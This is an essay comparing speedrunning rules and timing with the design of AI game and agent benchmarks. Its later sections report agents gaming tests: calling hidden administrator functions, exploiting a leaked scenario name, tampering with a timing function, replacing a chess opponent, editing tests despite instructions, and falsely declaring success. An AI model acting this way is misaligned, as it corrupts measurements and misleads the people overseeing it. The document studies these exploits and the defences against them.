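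In *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, a player can corrupt a save file by turning off the console while the game is writing it, and then exploit the damaged data. Such glitches can skip almost the entire game. Scully-Blaker describes a glitched run of *Pokémon Yellow* in which the hero leaves his house and arrives in the Hall of Fame, with no Pokémon and 0:00 on the game's clock. A general rule like that of ZeldaSpeedRuns could be read as either allowing or banning save corruption, because it allows saving and resetting as normal parts of play but bans tricks that involve physically manipulating the console. A community that wants a clear ruling has to name the technique in its rules.

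Some button combinations are impossible on the original hardware. A standard controller for *Super Mario Bros.* can't send left and right at the same time, but a keyboard can, so runners who use a keyboard must prevent the game from receiving both. The fastest tool-assisted run uses the combination and takes 4:54.032, while the fastest without it takes 4:54.265. Niftski's record is two frames slower than the best known time without the combination and 16 frames slower than the best with it. A submission on TASVideos cites the ban in live runs as one reason for making a version without the combination.

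Turbo controllers press a button rapidly while the player holds it down. Most rulebooks treat this as changing the inputs, because the player no longer makes each press. Some communities are less strict. One permits turbo up to a speed limit, set so that turbo gives no significant advantage over pressing the buttons by hand.

Emulators can run a game faster than the original console did, or remove slowdowns that happen on the console. The *Super Mario Bros.* moderators stopped accepting runs on one emulator, SNES9x, for these reasons, according to a notice beside GTAce's *Extra SMB1 Warpless Leaderboards*. In *Changes to emulator rules*, *Ocarina* moderators announced that from April 26, 2022 they would reject emulator times within 10% of the record in the game's less common categories. If the record is 40 minutes, an emulator run must take more than 44 minutes. This compromise lets newcomers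 take part without old hardware and keeps doubtful times away from the top of the list.

An *Ocarina* player can make Link malfunction in useful ways, without altering the game or the controller, by lifting one side of the cartridge in its slot to cause a bad connection. ZeldaSpeedRuns bans this because the player is manipulating the console. Yet players may modify a console to run games from another region, fit a longer control stick, or take the springs out of the shoulder buttons. Communities usually judge a controller change by whether it adds a new function or only makes the controller more comfortable. A rubber band around the stick is harder to classify because it adds no electronics but holds an input that the player's thumb would otherwise have to hold.

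### When a new glitch breaks a category

Players can respond to a powerful new glitch by banning it, accepting it or splitting the category. In early 2020 the *A Link to the Past* community voted to ban two glitches, Ice Breaker and Diver Down, from its "No Major Glitches" categories. In *Super Mario Bros.*, runners quickly accepted the flagpole glitch, which saves time at the end of some levels. Makers of tool-assisted runs had used it for years, but players thought it was impossible in live runs until the player sockfolder found a reliable method in 2016. The Any% category already allowed glitches, so the leading runners learned it.

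Communities more often split a category when a glitch removes most of the game. In *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, players learned to redirect the game to the code for its end credits, which cut the any% record from about 53 minutes to 12. The glitch stayed legal in any%, and players who preferred the old route got a category without it. Hemmingsen compares this to swimming, where the faster front crawl stayed legal in freestyle races and the breaststroke got its own event.

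Before code execution arrived, *Ocarina* players were split over the rules of a main category called No IM/WW. It banned item manipulation and wrong warps, as its initials suggest, but it also banned skipping certain scenes after a boss fight, which the name didn't mention. In a forum thread, *Difference between No IM/WW and No IM/WW (new)*, one player recalls that 47% voted to allow the skips and 53% voted against. The moderators renamed the old category because a list of arbitrary bans didn't represent what it was about. Because the vote was so close, they also created a new category that banned only item manipulation and wrong warps.

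The two categories would also treat future discoveries differently. The new one allows everything except the glitches it names. The old one existed to protect a route, so the same player expected it to ban any new glitch that changed the route much. Now called Ganondorf Source Requirement (GSR), it requires every item and song to come from one of its natural sources in the game. This bans any glitch that creates an item from nothing, even if nobody knew of the glitch when the moderators wrote the rule.

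### Code execution in *Ocarina of Time*

The *Ocarina* community faced a larger upheaval a few months later. Its any% record had fallen to just under 17 minutes in 2019, after four years of work. That year players discovered a glitch called stale reference manipulation. The game normally records the memory address of an object, such as something Link is carrying. The glitch makes the game keep using that address after the object has gone and other data has taken its place. The player can then overwrite that data by moving Link precisely.

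Players first used this to change what was in treasure chests. They soon saw that it could also supply half of what they needed for code execution, which means redirecting the game to instructions of their choice. The other half was a piece of memory they could fill with data that works as instructions, such as the name a player chooses for the save file. ZeldaSpeedRuns explains that this is why a popular route for new runners, which takes about five minutes, works only on the Japanese version and needs a different name on each console.

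On December 3, 2019, Crombie reported in *Zelda Runners* that code execution in *Ocarina of Time* could give Link items or change the game's language. He thought it was too difficult to appear in any% runs any time soon, but on February 1, 2020, he published *Ocarina of Time Beaten in Under 10 Minutes*.

The new methods caused a dispute over controllers. *Ocarina* always reads input from the first and third controller ports, so a second controller gave players more data. The required stick positions were too precise to hold by hand on both controllers in a live run. Players used programs to find the exact position and then fixed the stick there, sometimes with a rubber band, before starting the timer.

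Daniel Baamonde, one of the leading runners, told Kotaku that this raised the questions of whether preparation should count towards a run's time and whether players should be free to prepare with tools that they couldn't use during the run. In late February the community took the disputed runs off the leaderboard until it had decided.

Meanwhile, the community voted to ban code execution from every main category except any%. It allowed stale reference manipulation in all of them except GSR, MST (another restricted category) and Glitchless. Dannyb, one of the runners behind the new routes, later told Digital Trends that players banned code execution elsewhere "to preserve the uniqueness which brought those categories to life".

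Before the controller vote ended, players found a route that didn't need the third port. Baamonde used it on February 25 for the first run under eight minutes and called the route "Any% No Controversy". Another runner, Zudu, then lowered the record to 7:48. When the vote ended, 54 of 72 voters had approved aids such as rubber bands, and 52 had agreed that players could start a run with inputs already held. The disputed runs went back on the leaderboard.

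So the community accepted code execution in any% and kept the older ways of playing in the other categories. Any% runners lost the game they had spent years practising, but players of the other categories barely had to change. This partly supports Hemmingsen, who argues that speedrunners value collective knowledge of a game above skill at playing it. Accepting the discovery in any% fits that argument, but keeping it out of all the other main categories suggests that many players cared more about the skills those categories test.

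The record later fell to under four minutes, although Baamonde had thought eight might be the last whole-minute barrier anyone would break. The ruling on controllers also changed. In August 2024 Zelda Dungeon's *Ocarina of Time Speedrun Gets a Route Refresh* described a faster route on the Wii U that also involved a rubber band, but players couldn't submit it to the leaderboard because the rules by then permitted only one controller.

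### Why "glitchless" becomes a list

A category that bans all glitches sounds simpler than one that bans a few, but players can't agree on what a glitch is. A group of *Ocarina* runners found "such a gray area" that they voted on individual techniques instead. Their rules, on the glitchless page of ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time*, list 16 allowed techniques and 30 banned ones. Some of the decisions are hard to derive from any principle:

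| Allowed | Banned |
| --- | --- |
| Passing through the back of one particular door | Going through a wall |
| Using damage to push Link further | Using damage while dying with a fairy, to reach a ledge that is otherwise out of reach |
| Dying in order to restart somewhere more useful | Dying on a switch to avoid having to push a block onto it |

The people who wrote the list knew it was incomplete. Under their rules, any other questionable technique is "probably banned" if it isn't on the allowed list.

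Ricksand looks for a better definition and adopts a distinction from the YouTuber EZScape, who defines a glitch as an unintended mechanic with an unintended result. EZScape calls an intended mechanic with an unintended result an exploit, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning. For example, *Ocarina*'s designers clearly meant bombs to knock Link backwards, but they didn't mean players to jump off a ledge holding a bomb to travel further. Most runners think a glitchless run should allow tricks like this, so the definition has to allow them and still ban glitches.

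Ricksand applies three theories from the philosophy of sport to glitches. Formalism defines a game by its rules, but if the rules are the code, every glitch is allowed. Conventionalism goes by what the players agree on. This describes what speedrunners do, but it gives them no reason to prefer one agreement to another. Under interpretivism, what is allowed depends on what the game is meant to test. This bans too much, including dying on purpose to get to another place, because designers didn't intend death to be used that way.

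Ricksand himself proposes that a technique is legal if using it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. An explosion can push Link in that world, so the bomb jump is legal, but walking through a solid wall is not. Ricksand admits that the test doesn't help with abstract games and would disqualify most runs on current glitchless lists. It also seems to rule out saving, quitting and reloading, which he wants to allow. *Ocarina* players often do this to move Link to a fixed starting point faster than he could walk there, and nothing in the story explains how he gets there.

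Hemmingsen takes "glitchless" to mean that a category bans selected glitches, usually to preserve the parts of a game that runners enjoy. He knows of no category that bans even most glitches. Under "No Major Glitches" rules, one record for *Morrowind*, a role-playing game with nearly 450 quests, was still only 4 minutes 56 seconds. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a technique is really a glitch. Players can ask instead whether allowing it would spoil the category, which is easier to settle by a vote.

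The lists grow over time. The *Minecraft* moderators, for example, have added entries to their glitchless rules for trapping a boss called the wither, for a compass glitch, and for feeding a cookie to a parrot. The compass entry is labelled "bc", which would make it the 55th if the labels run in alphabetical order. Ricksand notes that *Ocarina* players also added an "unrestricted" version of glitchless that allows some techniques the ordinary one bans.

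### Who decides, and what happens to old runs

Moderators often put disputed rules to a vote, and the number of voters can be small. Only 72 people voted on controllers in *Ocarina*, while roughly 1,900 players had runs on the game's leaderboard some years later. Many of those players had probably moved on to other games, and active runners may be the right people to ask, although they also have an interest in protecting their own records.

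In October 2025, the speedrunning rules for *Super Mario Bros.* began allowing players to switch between a keyboard and a controller during a run. In February 2026, somebody proposed a ban, and a majority voted for it. The moderators had consulted two leading runners who both used the method and were rivals for the record. One of them, Niftski, then publicly accused the other of rigging the vote to hold him back. In July, after more comments from players, the moderators reversed the ban. Whether or not the accusation was true, the moderators had sought advice from people with a stake in the decision, who probably also knew the most about it.

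Rule changes also affect runs already submitted. Ricksand complains that under voted rules the same run can be a world record one month and illegal the next. Moderators have limited this disruption in several ways. The *Ocarina* team left old emulator runs in place when it introduced the 10% rule. Another community changed its glitchless rules to ban timing certain random events with a metronome, and its moderators moved the affected runs to a new category. The *Minecraft* team numbers each version of its rulebook and publishes every change of wording, so anyone can check which rules applied on a given date.

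### The cost of more categories

Splitting a category lets both sides of a dispute keep playing their way, but settling every dispute like this would multiply categories quickly. If each of the seven parts had only two options, a single game could have 128 categories. *Super Mario Bros.* has 40 categories on its board for unusual ones alone. One is for playing with one hand, and its record is only 2.6 seconds slower than the two-handed record.

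Every category adds work for moderators, who have to watch and check its runs. In iplaymario124's *Rule Changes*, the moderators of a Mario leaderboard explain why they removed four categories. Players had been able to define their own categories, which led to some that were "very silly or arbitrary" and to a lot of checking. One of the four required players to beat the game twice with different characters, and the other three had very few runners. A record in a category with so few runners is weak evidence of skill, since hardly anyone has tried to beat it. Agent benchmarks run the same risk if every harness gets its own ranking, because almost any model could then come first in one of them.

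Some communities try to keep only categories that require a substantially different route or different skills. Communities can also rank their categories. In *Category Rearrangement*, the *Super Mario Bros.* moderators promoted Glitchless from the board for unusual categories to a secondary place on the main board. The *Ocarina* moderators moved some minor categories from their main board to the one for unusual categories, based only on how many people were playing them. According to *Important Update Regarding Emulator Submissions*, a category can move back if it becomes active again.

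## How agents exploit games, harnesses and scorers

Speedrunners usually accept a trick if a player can do it with an ordinary controller in an unmodified game. That rule doesn't cover everything an AI agent can exploit. An agent can use a flaw in the game, get more from the harness than its builder intended, satisfy the scorer without doing the task, or rely on walkthroughs and solutions it may have memorised in training.

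*AI Finds A Way* (2026) has a simpler way to classify reward hacking, which means earning a reward in an effective but unintended way. Either the reward is flawed, or the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge. Designers fix a flawed reward by rewriting it, and a flawed environment by removing bugs or adding constraints. The boundary between the two is fuzzy because rewards and constraints together define the task. With games, it helps to divide the environment into game and harness, because benchmark developers can repair their own harness but usually want to leave a commercial game as it is.

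### Exploits of the game

In an early example, *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each one play, and combined the 50 highest scorers into the next network. On *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, this produced two odd strategies.

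In one exploit, the agent stopped trying to finish the level. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

The other strategy used a bug. The agent finished the first level and then jumped around, apparently at random. The game made the platforms blink and added points until the score approached a million, instead of moving on to the second level. The researchers noticed this while watching the agent play but could not explain it.

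The bug worked in only 8 of the network's 30 test games. Its average score was 263,242, which is typical of neither the games where the bug worked nor those where it failed. The next-best network from the same method averaged 16,673. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not change the game and presented the bug as a sign of what their method could find. That is reasonable, but the average is a very poor measure of how well the network plays *Q\*bert*.

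Gemini's fainting trick in *Pokémon* is harder to classify. When the whole team has fainted, the game returns the hero to a Pokémon Center and takes half the hero's money. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model sometimes made its team faint on purpose instead of trying to walk out of an area. Speedrunners use similar shortcuts, and even the glitchless rules for *Ocarina of Time* allow players to die to restart somewhere more useful.

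But Google's researchers treated the trick as a reasoning failure caused by context poisoning, in which false information gets into the model's goals or summaries and keeps misleading it. Claude tried the same thing on the theory that fainting might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center. The same button presses can therefore be a clever route or a mistake, and telling which requires comparing the time saved with the money lost and the walk back.

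In some benchmarks, finding glitches is part of the goal. Fujinuma and colleagues list discovery among the abilities that *SpeedrunBench* measures, and mention a *Super Mario Bros.* glitch that a speedrunner found 40 years after the game came out. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 2003 tool-assisted run of the whole game, 18,834 frames long. After 200 rounds, the model had shortened it by three frames, or about a twentieth of a second. Faster tool-assisted runs already existed, so the run could have been shortened further. The three-frame saving probably came from tidier inputs rather than a new glitch.

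### Exploits of the harness

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) is the best-documented recent case. Agents design a drone by choosing how much to protect each of seven parts. An agent can test 200 drones in up to ten batches, then submits one design for a final mission with 1,000 drones. To do well, it should work out why drones are lost. In some scenarios, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so most surviving drones have damaged antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna loses more drones.

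The researchers grew suspicious when some agents' reports included details about the scenario that the agents shouldn't have known. They found that a routine reply from the simulator included the experiment's internal name, which described the trap. One agent concluded from the name alone that conditions would change between the test flights and the final mission.

Thirteen models were affected, and they repeated the hidden name in 20% to 62% of their final reports. Survival in those trials averaged 18.5 points higher than after the researchers removed the name. Repeating the name is only a rough sign of using it, since an agent could use it silently or mention it without benefiting. The leak may not explain the whole gain. GLM-5.1's survival rate was 94% with the name and 66% without it, yet the researchers calculated that the best possible designs would achieve only 78% to 85%. Unless its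 leaked trials came from unusually easy scenarios, something else must have helped.

When DeepSeek V4 Pro had access to a command line, it went further, searching the simulator's interface and calling administrator functions that returned the true settings. In some sessions, agents also tried to reset the game after a failed final submission. The probing often hurt DeepSeek more than it helped, because the model used up its steps without submitting a valid design. Chen and colleagues hid the name, blocked access to the administrator functions, and took the paper's main results from the repaired version.

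Noticing the name and calling administrator functions both spoil the measurement, because the agent no longer has to find the causes by experiment. Noticing the name is hard to call cheating, since the agent was reading a normal reply carefully. Calling administrator functions is much closer to cheating, because the agent had to go looking for them.

Battleday and colleagues ran each agent product on DiG-bench in an isolated environment with access to only one session, "so the agents could not cheat by opening a new session." Players in DiG-bench have limited lives and a limited number of steps per level, so an agent with a second session could presumably take risks there and apply what it learned to the first. Because the researchers blocked this exploit before testing, their results don't show how often agents would have tried it.

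Many DiG-bench games have a "creative mode", where players can experiment without their steps counting towards the level's limit. It usually starts from a different position, so players can't simply work out a solution there and copy it. Experimenting in this mode is therefore part of the test, although running the same experiment in a second session would be cheating.

Agents can also interfere with an opponent. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models replaced the chess program they were playing against with a dummy. Beating a dummy is no evidence of how well a model plays chess, though we might at least learn something about a chess program from a glitch in it.

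### Exploits of the scorer

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, which involved the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. OpenAI used the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent to maximise its score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race quickly. But *CoastRunners* gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it.

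The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI suggested that agents could learn from human demonstrations, from occasional human feedback, or from experience with many similar games. A simpler remedy for a benchmark is to score the finishing time.

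DeepMind (2020) describes the points in *CoastRunners* as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which strategy is best, unless each position on the course has a value and the reward for a move is the change in value. In that case, a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing overall, because its gains and losses cancel out. *CoastRunners* instead gave points for the same targets repeatedly, so a boat could keep raising its score by circling.

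An agent can also satisfy a scorer by falsely declaring success, if the scorer relies on the agent's own report. Chen and colleagues found 39 sessions in which an agent declared success although its design fell clearly short of the required survival rate. GLM-4.7 declared its mission complete before receiving the result, which was 50.1%, below the 75% threshold. MiniMax M2 expressed confidence that its design was optimal, but only 31.9% of its drones survived.

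The researchers count these claims as hacking, but some look more like overconfidence. They caught the claims by comparing them with the measured survival rates. The scorer didn't need fixing because it had never relied on what the agents said. In a long game, though, a harness that stopped when the agent said it had won would record a false claim as a completion.

Scorers can have less obvious flaws too. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to audit ten popular benchmarks for software, web, desktop and command-line tasks. The audit found 219 flaws, and on most of the benchmarks its exploits got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The agents were deliberately looking for flaws, so the result shows how weak the scorers were, not how often an ordinary agent would cheat.

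If speed affects the score, the clock is part of the scorer and needs protection too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a report by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with a timing function to fool the scoring program, much as if a speedrunner had tampered with the moderators' stopwatch.

### Prior knowledge

Memorised solutions are harder to control because the agent doesn't have to do anything unusual to use them. In the blogger's *FireRed* run, Fable 5 was told not to rely on memory, but it wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. The blogger noticed this in the model's notes and, in *The Brave Wanderer*, attributes half of Fable 5's fluent play to memorised walkthroughs.

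The blogger then tested the same model and harness on *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a January 2026 Chinese translation of a Spanish fan-made game. A new map is a better safeguard than an instruction to forget the old one, but Fable 5 can still use its general knowledge of how *Pokémon* games work.

Memory can also mislead a model. In the remakes of *Red* and *Blue*, the player must bring tea to a thirsty guard. The original games have no such item, but while playing *Blue*, Gemini several times treated the tea as necessary and spent many hours trying to find it or hand it over.

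When testers can't rule out prior knowledge of a game, they can limit what they claim. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested several versions of an agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, the simplest version completed every level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. But the games came out before the model, so they may have been in its training data. Rodionov therefore claims only that agents have mastered the public set, and says nothing about new games.

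Another option is to allow the published solutions and measure their effect. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 25 classic text adventures in which every model gets two runs, one with the official hints and one without. A model that reads the hints in the run that provides them isn't exploiting anything.

### When an exploit counts as skill

Whether an exploit is skill or cheating depends on what the tester wants to find out. Finding the *Q\*bert* bug is a success if the aim is to see how well an agent can explore a game's workings, but the run should not count if the aim is to see whether the agent can clear the levels as designed. A speedrunning community would put runs that use the bug in a different category from runs that clear the levels as designed.

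Reading a file that contains the solution spoils both measurements, because the agent then neither discovers nor solves anything itself. Once Gemini 3.1 Pro had the rules in DiG-bench, it won nearly every game and stopped using creative mode almost entirely. The rules contained no strategies, so Gemini still had to plan its moves, but it no longer had to make the discoveries that the benchmark measures. In a security audit like the one by Wang and colleagues, however, the tester would want the agent to find a hidden solution file.

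Reviewers make these judgements more consistently when they check whether the agent used only the declared actions, whether it reached the stated goal, and whether the rules permitted the method in advance.

| Case | Only declared actions? | Stated goal reached? | Permitted in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circling in *CoastRunners* | Yes | High score, but no finish | No known rule |
| Baiting an enemy in *Q\*bert* | Yes | High score, but level unfinished | No known rule |
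| Using the *Q\*bert* bug | Yes | High score in 8 of 30 games | No known rule |
| Fainting to travel in *Pokémon* | Yes | Not by itself | No known rule |
| Reading the leaked name in *CausalGame* | Yes | Higher survival | No |
| Calling administrator functions in *CausalGame* | No | Often no valid design | No |
| Declaring a false victory in *CausalGame* | Yes | No | No |
| Opening a second session in DiG-bench | No | Blocked in advance | No |
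| Recalling Oak's Parcel | Yes | Helped progress | No, instructions forbade it |
| Searching for tea in *Blue* | Yes | No, it wasted hours | No known rule |
| Playing public ARC-AGI-3 games that the model may have seen | Yes | Yes | Yes, for claims about the public set |
| Using hints in *TextQuests* | Yes | Depends on the model | Yes, in one of the two runs |

The first test catches the clearest abuses, but it misses the leaked name and Oak's Parcel. In both cases, the agent made ordinary moves and had information it shouldn't have used. The second test works only if the tester has stated the real goal. OpenAI wanted the boat to finish the race but rewarded it for its score, which was very high.

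Whether a trick is allowed is the hardest question to settle, because designers rarely think of a trick before an agent uses it. The answer can be unclear even for tools the designers supply. One version of Rodionov's agent had a program in its workspace that stops a planned series of moves as soon as a prediction proves wrong. None of the prompts mentioned the program, but the agent was free to find and use it. A stricter tester might have counted that as undeclared help.

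The rules can also change during a run. When viewers asked Joel Zhang whether his interventions in the first Gemini run were cheating, he said no, because the project was still in development. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* accepts that he was open about this, but calls the test "tainted". Both positions make sense, because Zhang broke no rule, but he added a tool after seeing Gemini get stuck, so it can't count as permitted in advance.

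If the rules don't cover a trick, it is unfair to accuse an agent of cheating for using it. The tester can still decide that the score doesn't measure what the test was meant to measure.

### Whether instructions prevent exploits

The simplest defence is to tell the agent not to exploit flaws. How well this works varies enormously, and the best measurements come from programming and data analysis, not from long games.

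Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents prediction tasks with built-in shortcuts. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up much of an answer instead of learning to predict it. This raised the public score but did not help on hidden data about new users. Half the runs included a rule against such shortcuts.

Zhong and colleagues gave models programming tasks after changing the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed the tests must have cheated. Even the loosest prompt forbade changing the tests. The strictest also told the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a faulty test, and not to tailor its code to pass.

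| Tasks | Model | Exploits without the rule or with a looser prompt | Exploits with the rule or the strictest prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | Average of seven agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| Data analysis | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Data analysis | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Short programming tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short programming tasks | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Larger software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
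| Larger software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

The 54.0% figure is more worrying than the 60.2%, because those agents had a rule against the shortcut. Without the rule, the researchers asked the agents only to maximise the public score, and the shortcut did that. The agents also mostly cheated knowingly. In runs that two AI judges both classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents usually showed that they had recognised the problem. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment didn't help. They took the shortcut in 56.3% of runs with this extra step and 55.6% without it.

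GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% shows that an instruction can work very well. The strictest prompt may have worked better than a plain ban because it gave the model something else to do when it found a faulty test. This explanation is supported by another experiment, in which Zhong and colleagues let models end the larger repair tasks by flagging them for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A game harness could similarly let agents flag a level that seems broken or a goal that seems impossible.

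Agents may use exploits more often in long games. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. Success on the unaltered tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%. An agent in a long game gets far more feedback and many more chances to try again, but these experiments don't show how much that would increase cheating.

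Limiting agents' access is more reliable than asking them not to cheat, though it can hurt their performance. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the models also did worse on the unaltered tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised particular tests. The repair to *CausalGame* didn't have this drawback, because an agent doesn't need the experiment's internal name to design a drone.

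## How time, effort and attempts are counted

Ranking agents by time can be misleading even when the time is measured accurately. In the PokéAgent competition, the 2025 contest on the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, the fifth-place agent took three times as long as the winner but made fewer than half as many decisions. Which of them played better depends on whether the organisers count time or decisions, and perhaps also on how many attempts each team made before submitting a run.

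### How speedrunners measure time

Speedrunners mainly use four clocks, and each removes a different unfairness:

| Clock | Unfairness it removes | Remaining problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real time | Players can't gain by planning in menus or pausing the game | Faster hardware loads the game sooner |
| Time without loading | Players with faster disks or consoles have no advantage | Somebody has to detect the loading screens reliably |
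| In-game time | Loading and most hardware differences usually don't count | The game's timer may ignore part of the play |
| Frame count | Rounding errors and differences in console speed don't matter | Time spent while the game is frozen doesn't count |

Real time is the easiest to check, because anyone with a video of the run can measure it. Players still have to agree on where the run starts and stops. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the timer starts when the player gains control of Mario and stops just after he reaches the axe behind the final boss.

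A game's own timer can be a poor record of how long somebody played. Many timers stop in menus. In some games, loading an old save also restores the old time, so the total leaves out time spent on failed attempts. The glitched *Pokémon Yellow* run that ended with 0:00 on the clock is an extreme case.

*Submission #10103* (FractalFusion, 2025) gives the length of one tool-assisted run of *Pokémon Sapphire* in three ways. The run takes 79,129 frames, counted from power-on. At 59.73 frames a second, that is 22 minutes 4.8 seconds, but the game's clock shows 0:20. That clock displays only hours and minutes, so two runs whose lengths differ by almost a minute can show the same time.

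Frame counts are exact, but they don't always reflect small differences in play. *Super Mario Bros.* moves on to the next level only at intervals of 21 frames, about a third of a second. A player who finishes a level 20 frames sooner may therefore start the next one no earlier.

### What agent benchmarks count

A person's thinking time counts as part of the run. A harness can freeze the game while an agent thinks, so that no game time passes, as the harnesses for the Claude, GPT and Gemini Pokémon streams all did. Karten and colleagues write that none of the streams' measures penalised slow thinking. That is true of step counts but not of Gemini's 406.5 hours, which included the time the model took to reply.

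Freezing the game while the agent thinks matters more in platform games than in Pokémon. Without it, a slow agent in Pokémon mostly just loses time, because a character who stands still is usually safe. In a platform game, an agent that stops to think in front of an enemy may lose a life.

Step counts leave out thinking time. ARC Prize counts actions in ARC-AGI-3 because they show how much experience of a game an agent needed, whereas cost shows how much computing it used. But a step count also depends on how much of the game the harness lets an agent play in one step.

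Tokens and dollars are better measures of how much reasoning a model did. Karten and colleagues also ran a track for two-player Pokémon battles, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21 turns a battle and GPT-5.2 averaged 18. GPT-5.2 generated 79 times as many tokens per turn as Gemini and cost $1.25 a battle. Gemini cost 7 cents and had the higher rating. Counting turns would hide this difference. However, dollar figures go out of date when providers change their prices, and token counts aren't strictly comparable between models that split text differently.

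A time limit can also change how an agent plays. The default timers in the battling track allowed 60 to 90 seconds per turn, which was too short for many language models. Some agents ran out of time and lost, while others switched to a simpler method when they had little time left. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with a much longer timer, so people can judge an agent's reasoning separately from its speed.

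### The PokéAgent speedrunning competition

In the speedrunning track, the game kept running at a fixed frame rate while the agent chose its next action. The harness gave agents the screen and some information about their team, but not the state of puzzles or which items they had. The organisers ranked agents by how many of 15 milestones they reached, then by time, then by number of actions.

The PokéAgent Challenge allowed any method as long as a neural network chose the final action. The organisers had apparently planned to adjust scores for how much the harness helped the agent, but after feedback from the community they ranked entries on raw results alone.

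Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six reached the end by beating the first gym leader. Here are four of the six, with human times for comparison:

| Place | Player | Time | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| – | Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes | Live play |
| 1 | Heatz | 40:13 | Neural networks trained from programs that a language model wrote |
| 2 | Hamburg PokéRunners | 1:14:43 | Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning |
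| – | Average human player | 1:22:05 | Live play |
| 3 | Anthonys | 1:29:17 | Language model with a path-finder |
| 5 | Deepest | 2:04:29 | Language model with a path-finder and a guidebook |

The two teams that trained their own networks beat the average human player, unlike the teams that relied on a language model during play. Heatz still took more than twice as long as the best speedrunner.

Junik Bae, who entered as Heatz, used a language model mainly before the run. The model divided the route into subgoals, each with a test for whether the agent had reached it, and wrote a program for each one. When a program failed, the model read a short log and revised either the program or the subgoal.

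Bae then trained neural networks to imitate the working programs and improved them with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The finished networks acted faster than the programs and found improvements such as shorter routes, skipped battles and quicker use of menus.

Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training and gave it a guidebook and pictures of the buildings it needed to find. Because thinking took time, the model normally had 512 reasoning tokens but could switch to 2,048 for difficult decisions.

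Heatz finished in 1,608 steps, averaging 1.5 seconds per step. Deepest took 649 steps, the fewest of the six finishers, but averaged 11.5 seconds per step. It would also have had the shortest time if its steps had averaged less than 3.7 seconds, so a faster model or server could have changed the ranking without the agent making better decisions.

The organisers gave Deepest a special award for completing the route in the fewest steps. The step count may exaggerate its advantage, because its path-finder can plan a long walk at once. But neither the time nor the step count includes training, and Heatz's networks had practised in the game before the scored run. Counting all the experience each agent needed would put Deepest much further ahead.

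The second-placed team, the Hamburg PokéRunners, tried penalising their networks for each step, but the networks became too cautious and stopped making progress. The team went back to rewarding only useful behaviour, such as reaching new places and winning badges, rather than training directly for speed.

### Live play and edited runs in SpeedrunBench

*SpeedrunBench*, from October 2026, measures speed in nine games, including platform games, racing games and the strategy game *Civilization*. Fujinuma and colleagues report frames rather than hours for live play, one of the benchmark's three settings. These results therefore measure how efficiently the models played, but not how long they took to compute their moves.

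In the two offline settings, an agent edits a list of inputs over many rounds. After each round, it learns how many frames the run took to reach the goal, or how far the run got if it failed. The agent starts with nothing in one setting and with a working but slow run in the other.

On the first level of *SuperTux*, the slow run was a live attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol that took 9,498 frames. The human record is about 1,730. The last column below shows what happened when an agent could test up to 200 versions of its list in each round before submitting one:

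| Model | From nothing | From the slow run | From the slow run, with extra tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Without the extra tests, every model that began with the slow run stayed within 12% of that run's time. Five of the six that began with nothing finished in about a quarter of that time or less. So the slow run helped GLM 5.2, which couldn't finish without it, but slowed the others.

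A likely reason is that changing an early input puts the hero in a different place, so the later inputs no longer fit. Small edits may leave most of the run working, but a faster route can require rewriting nearly all the inputs. An agent with only one test per round has little chance to get such a large rewrite working before it has to submit.

The extra tests cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result from 9,428 frames to 1,847. Both results used 200 rounds, but the number of test runs rose from 200 to as many as 40,000. Comparing the two results by rounds would count the effort as equal.

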